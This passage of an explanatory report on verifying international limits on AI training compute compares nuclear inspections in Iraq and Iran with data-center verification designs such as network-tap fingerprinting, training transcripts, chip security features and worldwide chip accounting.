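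Finding the drives intact would be more informative than finding them wiped. Only one guilty owner and 24 innocent ones left their drives intact, so the chance that such an owner is guilty falls to 4 percent. A guilty owner who knows this may wipe the real drives, take them away and leave a rack of harmless ones in their place. The inspector would therefore need reason to believe that the drives she was examining were the ones the cluster had used.

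These calculations can't determine what a government should do about a suspicion of 67 percent. That may be plenty to justify requesting another visit but far too little to justify bombing a building. Daley makes a similar point about the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The governments, not seismologists, chose these numbers, based on how much uncertainty each could accept.

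### Facts that change the ratio

Timing can make an ordinary act suspicious. Suppose an innocent company wipes its whole cluster about once a year, so the chance of a wipe in any given week is about 2 percent. If 80 percent of guilty owners would wipe theirs in the week after an inspection request, a wipe that week is about 40 times as likely from a guilty owner as from an innocent one. Seeing one would raise a 20 percent probability of guilt to 91 percent. Satellites photographed building work at Parchin after the agency had asked to visit, and the work looked suspicious for the same reason.

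That calculation assumes that innocent owners ignore the request, but they may have secrets to protect too. As Daley points out, the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and inspectors could learn where a rival state's computing bottlenecks lie. If another 20 percent of innocent owners wipe their drives that week for that reason, the ratio falls to just under 4, and the suspicion reaches only about 48 percent. Inspectors can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what they will look at and copy, so that innocent owners have less to hide.

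A departure from routine also raises the ratio. If a company wipes customer drives every month and keeps its job records for five years, another wipe is not unusual. If it also deletes the job records for one spring, it can't explain that by its usual policy. An owner who has promised to leave particular drives alone can't cite routine as a reason for wiping them, and would need to show that someone did it by mistake.

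A documented innocent reason lowers the ratio, especially if the document predates the suspicion and someone else holds a copy. If an owner wiped leased servers on 30 May, a contract requiring their return to the leasing company on 1 June is good evidence of an innocent reason. A document that the owner produces only after the accusation is weaker evidence. Iraq once told UN inspectors that 15 missile warheads had arrived at a site called Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them there the next day, and it gave them a document to support this. Aerial photographs from 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction, according to an inspectors' account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008).

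Inspectors can also count one suspicious fact several times. Suppose an owner wiped the drives, sent trucks away and closed a backup account, and each of these has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three were independent, together they would multiply the odds by eight and raise a suspicion of 20 percent to 67 percent. But a company that replaces its old servers does all three in the same week. If they count as one piece of evidence for that reason, the odds only double, and the suspicion rises to 33 percent.

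### Iraq's unrecorded destruction

In the summer of 1991, while inspectors were chasing Iraq's enrichment magnets, Iraq was also secretly destroying chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Resolution 687 required it to give these up under international supervision. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for these weapons, and the IAEA for the nuclear program.

Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programs, had persuaded Saddam Hussein to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on recordings of Saddam's meetings. The leadership expected the inspections to be short and feared that a full confession would give the United States a pretext to attack. In early July, Kamel ordered the destruction of much of what Iraq had not declared. Iraq later said it had wanted to remove items that would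 "complicate matters and prolong the process", according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by the commission's successor, UNMOVIC.

Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had kept weapons back, and said it had since destroyed them. These included about two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraq then had to prove they were gone, but in a 1997 letter to the Security Council it described the destruction as "entirely unrecorded" and said it had not foreseen having to prove it.

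Inspectors dug up fragments to reconstruct what Iraq had destroyed, but thorough destruction left less evidence to find. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) reports that Iraq had declared more than 1,000 bombs of one type destroyed, but inspectors could not account for about 500 because so little of them remained. Inspectors also found no remnants of some 50 conventional missile warheads, and Iraq supplied no inventory for more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant.

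Laboratories found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on fragments of warheads that Iraq said had never held chemical agent. Iraq also said that 550 missing artillery shells filled with mustard gas no longer mattered because their contents would have decayed. But inspectors recovered a dozen such shells from a former storage site and found the mustard still 94 to 97 percent pure after seven years. UNSCOM therefore had good reasons to distrust Iraq, even though Iraq had destroyed most of what it said it had.

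Kamel's defection in August 1995 made this distrust worse. The documents Iraq then handed over showed that it had misled inspectors for four years, and UNSCOM had to withdraw favorable conclusions it had given the Security Council. The CIA later judged that the defection persuaded Iraq to adopt a policy of disclosure, but few outsiders believed the policy had changed. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar announcement, notes that Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam ordered full cooperation that August.

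Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains part of this behavior. Both further revelations and further denials made the UN unlikely to lift its sanctions, and Saddam had trouble controlling his own officials. *Sanctions with Inspectors* adds that subordinates feared his anger if they disclosed something new, even with permission. To inspectors, hesitation caused by this fear looks much like an attempt to hide a weapon.

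Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. Iraq began to excavate one of its 1991 destruction sites to help establish how much it had destroyed, according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry. It also named scientists who had helped destroy its anthrax, but the UN withdrew the inspectors before they could interview the scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. In June 2003, three months after the United States and its allies invaded, Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of resumed programs or significant quantities of forbidden items, though such items might still exist (Blix 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*).

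After the invasion, the coalition set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. The group's *Nuclear* concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it. It also explained why suspicion had been reasonable at first. In May 1991 Kamel had ordered staff to hide nuclear equipment and documents, and to leave at least one full set of the documents with a senior scientist. Two scientists had also kept enrichment documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, hoping to resume the work one day.

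### The mistake about Iraq

The missing records were good evidence that Iraq had forbidden weapons in 1991. Governments were wrong to treat the same gap as evidence that Iraq still had them in 2003. Destruction records would be missing whether a state had hidden its weapons or secretly destroyed them, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Analysts made this mistake in at least two ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that they may have assumed anything without absolute proof of destruction still existed and worked. Iraq's clumsy but genuine attempts at openness also seemed to confirm to them that it could hide evidence, according to excerpts in Time from *Misreading Intentions*, an internal CIA review from January 2006 that the National Security Archive (2012) obtained. In further excerpts in *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), the CIA faults analysts for spending too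 little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed, and for neglecting what else a paranoid dictatorship might want to protect, such as its security and reputation.

The US WMD Commission, which investigated the prewar intelligence, records the defense that analysts could hardly have concluded Saddam had no weapons of mass destruction, since he had used such weapons, lied about them and obstructed inspectors. That is fair, but the analysts could have reported that Iraq's behavior was consistent both with having the weapons and with having none, instead of confidently choosing one answer. Better records might still not have prevented the war, because by 1998 the United States had made clear that it wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

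The distinction between past and present guilt also applies to Iran. LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* discusses an article in which Scott Peterson connected the CIA's review with Iran's apparent removal of traces of earlier weapons work. A government that has stopped such work still has a reason to hide it. The refurbishment of Parchin therefore gives much more support to the suspicion that something happened there before 2004 than to any suspicion about what Iran was doing in 2012.

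A company that deleted a forbidden model without witnesses would find it even harder than Iraq did to prove the destruction. Iraq could dig up pieces of its warheads, but inspectors can't tell from an erased drive whether the company deleted its only copy or one of three.

### Whether obstruction should count as guilt

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosure and Iraq controlled the most important information. If inspectors had to prove a violation using only the evidence an owner left behind, a guilty owner would have reason to leave as little as possible.

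Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors can prove a violation at 90 percent of guilty sites that haven't been cleaned but at only 10 percent of those that have, and that the punishment for a proven violation is 100 units. Cleaning then cuts a guilty owner's expected punishment from 90 units to 10. To deter cleaning, the penalty for the clean-up itself would have to exceed 80 units, which is almost as severe as the punishment for the violation.

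But a penalty that large would also fall on innocent owners, who made up 8 of the 24 who had torn up floors and 56 of the 75 who had wiped drives in the illustrations above. Some would stop wiping to avoid the penalty, but others have a duty to their customers to erase data, so a penalty for wiping alone would mostly punish ordinary data centers.

A preservation demand would make the inference fairer. Inspectors would tell the owner which drives and records to keep, and until when, before drawing any conclusion from a loss. Suppose 60 percent of guilty owners break such a demand and only 2 percent of innocent ones do, mostly by accident. A guilty owner is then 30 times as likely to break it, so a breach raises the probability of guilt from 20 percent to 88 percent. If 20 of 100 owners were guilty, about 12 guilty owners and 2 innocent ones would face a penalty.

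American civil courts follow a similar principle. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can face sanctions for losing electronic files it should have kept for a lawsuit, if it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and they can't be replaced. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the files were unfavorable, but only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. An inspectorate would find intent harder to prove, because it can't compel a government's engineers to testify.

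The demand has to be narrow enough for an honest owner to obey. A data center can't freeze all its storage and stay in business, but it could set aside the job records, the training logs and the latest checkpoint of each large run. In the earlier example, one checkpoint is 1.4 terabytes, so all of this would fit on a single large disk. The owner could keep the disk on site under the inspectors' seal, which would protect the owner's secrets until both sides agreed on how to examine it.

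Penalties for obstruction also work badly if owners who tell the truth are punished just as heavily. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and got nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread". *Sanctions with Inspectors* attributes much of Iraq's concealment to the belief that its enemies would punish it whatever it revealed. An owner who confesses to a forbidden run therefore needs to expect a lighter penalty than one who erases the evidence. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspections or the loss of market access, which would make it possible to punish confession less than erasure.

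Even a clear demand to preserve evidence has limits. Resolution 687 in effect required Iraq to preserve its weapons until inspectors could supervise their destruction. Iraq broke it, but the breach did not show which weapons remained twelve years later. At a data center, the demand also gives the owner a warning. The owner can erase the keys at once and claim to have done so the previous week, so inspectors can rely on a breach only if they can establish what existed when the demand arrived. An agreement can avoid giving this warning by including a duty to preserve that applies before anyone is under suspicion.

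## Records that must be set up before an inspection

The IAEA starts collecting evidence at declared nuclear plants long before it suspects anything. It relies less on particles there than on accounts of the nuclear material and on seals and cameras that its inspectors install in advance.

The accounts work much like a bank statement. The operator records every delivery and shipment, and inspectors periodically measure what is in the building. They then calculate:

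material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 519.2, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 0.8 kilograms.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. An inspector threads a wire through the lid of a drum and secures the wire with a metal cap. The agency has already photographed the scratches on the inside of the cap. If the wire is intact a year later and the scratches match the photograph, it is very unlikely that anyone has opened the drum.

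Seals and cameras can't show what happened before inspectors installed them or after someone removed them. Iran stopped giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recordings from some of the agency's cameras in February 2021, and removed 27 cameras in June 2022. The IAEA could then no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made, and new cameras would not have shown what happened in the months without recordings.

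Several research groups want something similar for data centers, because an owner can erase ordinary logs. Their designs differ, but most follow the same sequence of steps.

### From a recording to a check

The first step is to record what goes in and out of the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Fused glass fiber in the tap splits the light, so that one copy of the traffic continues to its destination and another goes to a recorder.

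The recorder computes a hash of each stretch of traffic, which is a fingerprint of fixed length, here 256 bits, that anyone can calculate from the data. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same fingerprint. The owner keeps the data, while the inspectorate receives only the fingerprints and logs when they arrive. Lodging a fingerprint is called a commitment, because the owner can no longer change the data without inspectors being able to tell.

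Months later, inspectors pick some of the fingerprints at random and ask for the data behind them. An owner who has deleted or altered the data fails the check. A failed check is much stronger evidence than a wiped drive, because the fingerprints prove that the records existed.

If the data matches, a secure facility repeats that part of the computation. If the computation answered a customer's question, the facility runs the declared model on the same question and compares the answer with the recorded one. A mismatch may mean that the owner used a different model or did different work.

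Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they go, so the order of additions can change the result. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, since it rounds away each small number. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that two widely used programs for running models give exactly repeatable results if the owner records these details and the software avoids certain operations whose order is unpredictable. Its tests cover models answering questions, not training.

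### How many records to check

If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1 percent are false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The total number of records barely matters, so a large site needs about as many checks as a small one to detect the same fraction of false records.

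But a forbidden run may take up a tiny fraction of a large site's work. Suppose an owner secretly uses 1,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s for the 29-day run in the earlier example and records it as customer work. If every chip produces records at the same rate, 1 percent of the records from those 29 days are false, but only 0.08 percent of the full year's records are. If inspectors spread 300 checks over the year, they have a 21 percent chance of finding a false record. They would need about 3,800 checks to raise that chance to 95 percent.

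The owner might also produce no records for the hidden run. A cluster can load its training text once and then compute for weeks without sending anything outside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the outside cables do not directly prevent hidden work. They aim mainly to stop the results from leaving, and acknowledge that an owner could still hide some data in ordinary answers to customers.

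Inspectors therefore also need to check that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the machines could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a power meter is a weak way to check this when the owner is trying to cheat. They calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't rule out, as a fraction of the machines' declared capacity. On Nvidia A100 accelerators, the worst case was 1.16, so the power record set no useful limit. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known operating conditions, the fraction fell to as little as 0.059.

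That is a large improvement, but 5.9 percent of a big site is still a lot of computation. If the figure also held for 100,000 H100s, the owner could hide the work of 5,900 of them, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about five days.

### Training transcripts

A training transcript is a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat a training run in pieces. It contains the program, its settings, the training text in order, and checkpoints of the weights saved at regular intervals. The developer files a fingerprint of each checkpoint during the run. Inspectors later choose two neighboring checkpoints, repeat the training from the first, and check whether they arrive at the second.

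In the earlier example, hourly checkpoints over 29 days would divide the run into 696 segments, each of which takes 1,000 chip-hours to repeat. If one segment in ten were false, repeating 29 randomly chosen segments would reveal at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. This would take about 4 percent of the original run's computation. Storage would be cheap, since all the checkpoints would fit on 35 large hard disks at roughly €500 each.

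Transcripts would be especially useful for establishing how much computation went into a model, which can't be determined from the weights alone. They could also support an innocent owner's claim that a run stayed below a treaty's limit. However, even a perfect transcript of one run doesn't rule out a second. A 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, addresses this by having the chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. Inspectors could then ask for a transcript that explains each snapshot.

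Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of cryptographic proof of training, and three include rerunning declared work. But according to Baker and colleagues, detecting programs and data designed to pass a partial rerun while concealing something else is an unsolved problem.

Network recorders are harder to use for training than for customer questions. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya hosted by MIRI, explains that a few hundred accelerators can serve customers as a self-contained unit with modest traffic to the outside. A training run may use a whole cluster as one unit, so inspectors would have to guard the cluster as a single enclosure or tap the much faster connections inside it, probably by recording random samples of the traffic.

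### Records made by the chips themselves

Some accelerators already have security features that could produce records without a separate device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how these work. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and it can then issue a signed report of the software it is running. A protected area called a trusted execution environment, which Nvidia's H100 has, keeps the data and program hidden even from the machine's owner.

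A chip could in principle use these features to sign fingerprints of the model and data it processed. According to the paper, they need more research before governments could rely on them. An attacker may be able to infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing, and if someone breaks the built-in encryption method, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the protection did not cover jobs spread across several GPUs. Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation of chips, so that limit may be out of date.

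Trust in the manufacturer is a harder problem. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks trusted execution environments could make it possible to monitor AI while protecting users' privacy, but questions whether their security assumptions are acceptable. China would have to believe that an American company's chips report accurately and contain no back door, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, inspecting the full structure of a finished advanced chip would destroy it. New chip features would also take years to design and reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

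### How the main designs compare

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 Oxford report, proposes two designs. The first makes the commitments with security features in existing chips, and the second with new network devices and enclosures around the hardware. In both, the checks take place in a neutral data center that the rival states build and guard together, so that neither can read the other's data. The report estimates that simple devices outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but says many questions about the cost and difficulty of a full network system remain unanswered. It rates rules on data center computation as unverifiable today.

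Cankaya would instead put the checking facility inside each owner's building, so that no confidential data leaves the site, even encrypted. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, would repeat the same computation and release a result only if their outputs matched. But every monitored site would need its own facility, which creates more places where secrets could leak.

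| Design | Hardware needed | How it protects secrets | Cost and time | Built or tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features with a neutral data center | Recent accelerators and a jointly guarded data center | Neither state can read the data during checks | Potentially quick for recent chips, but insecure ones may need replacing | Chip features exist, but the full system does not |
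| Network devices with a neutral data center | New recorders, enclosures and a jointly guarded data center | Neither state can read the data during checks | Months for simple devices, unknown for a full system | Related network technology is mature |
| Recorder on outside cables | Taps and a device that filters hidden signals from the traffic | Inspectors receive only fingerprints | At most about €22.5 million to store a year of data from 100,000 GPUs | Slow software simulation |
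| Full system with checks on site | Taps, three independent checking clusters, sensors and guards | Data never leaves the owner's building | Target below 10 percent of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally below 1 percent | Working draft, with tests of some parts |
| Power meters and repeated work | Meters and a secure place to rerun the work | Depends on where the rerun takes place | No estimate | Measurements on A100s |

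The storage estimate comes from Cankaya and colleagues, who assume that 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and that every token leaves in its own 200-byte message. A year of that traffic is about 1,260 petabytes, which would fill 45,000 large hard disks. They estimate that storing it would cost less than 1 percent as much as the data center. Ordinary compression and sending several tokens in each message would considerably reduce the storage needed.

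Their simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a common link at the edge of a data center. Specialized hardware should be much faster, and the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 network devices to record and timestamp its traffic. Unlike the exchange's recorders, though, those used for inspections would have to be protected against the government of the country they are in.

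### Tampering, secrets and false alarms

Nuclear researchers have long faced a similar problem with warheads: inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, and its owner wants to hide the design. Cankaya describes systems that analyze the warhead's radiation inside a closed computer and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. After about three decades of work, researchers have not built electronics that both sides can trust for anything beyond very simple tasks.

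Cankaya avoids relying on any chip that both sides must trust, partly because someone in a chip factory can sabotage a circuit without changing its visible layout. Each side calculates the fingerprints with its own hardware, and the shared parts are glass splitters and other simple optical components that either side can examine under a microscope. The arrangement still needs cameras, sensors or guards to stop the owner from running an extra cable around the tap. Tamper-evident seals help, but Cankaya doubts that seals alone will withstand a capable state in the near future.

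Fingerprints can also reveal secrets if each covers too little data. A language model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so if a fingerprint covered only one, an inspector could calculate the fingerprint of every token and look up the one she received. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialized chip could guess a sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Guessing would be impractical if each fingerprint covered at least ten tokens.

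Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need to show anyone the data. They let an owner prove mathematically that a private computation followed agreed rules without revealing the inputs. In one experiment Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU. At that speed, 100 such GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the site's answers broke the rules. Larger models would take longer, and reproducing an accelerator's exact rounding inside such a proof is still unsolved.

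Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a software error or a damaged disk, inspectors who check 3,000 records a day would get about 110 false alarms a year. Ignoring them would let a cheater blame a violation on an error, but treating each as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but leaves the investigation itself to others. Without a reliable way to trace faults, a commitment would lose some of its main advantage over a wiped drive, because missing data would again have a common innocent explanation.

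### Whether states would agree to the recorders

The technical designs depend on governments letting a rival's equipment into their most valuable data centers, including any that do military or intelligence work. The Oxford report suggests keeping AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, which would make inspections easier to accept, but says that without political will most AI computation will remain unverifiable. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop a scheme before its technical limits do.

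Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could expose confidential information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They recommend monitoring only large-scale computation and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The proponents answer that states refuse limits partly because verification is lacking. When asked in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Reliable records could address that worry, though a government that wants to win the race anyway would still refuse limits.

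States could also start with simpler arrangements. Koopmanschap and Barten describe switching off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and continuously checking that they stay off. This is the closest data center equivalent to a sealed drum. Inspectors would not need to understand any software, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

### Data centers that nobody declares

These recorders cannot help at an undeclared data center, because none would be installed there. Similarly, the IAEA's seals and cameras in Iran covered declared plants and could not have recorded the work at Varamin. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing hardware from the scope of their design. Strict monitoring might encourage a cheat to move forbidden work to an undeclared site.

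Proponents reply that inspectors can account for the chips, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new accelerator from the factory to a monitored building, and states could halt production at any factory that refused to allow this.

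Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but only 15 percent to particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Whether that is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. If the missing chips are comparable to H100s, a thousandth of them, or about 1,000 chips, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. To rule out a hidden group of that size, inspectors would need a worldwide count accurate to about one chip in 20,000. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take 100,000 chips, so a count accurate to about one in 200 would be enough. These figures exclude gaming GPUs, although the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialized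 AI chips, according to the Oxford report.

An accurate chip count would become more useful over time if it included every new chip, because hidden chips eventually fail or become outdated. But better training methods could let an evader do more with the same old chips, so the hidden chips would not necessarily become less of a problem.

Proponents would rely on intelligence to find what the count misses. The Oxford report says states would use it to check whether declarations are complete. Baker and colleagues add interviews and whistleblower programs, which states could set up with little preparation. They consider the effectiveness of these measures unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Iraq's enrichment program employed thousands of people, and an engineer who fled helped expose it. A hidden site with 1,000 accelerators might need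 only a few dozen people.
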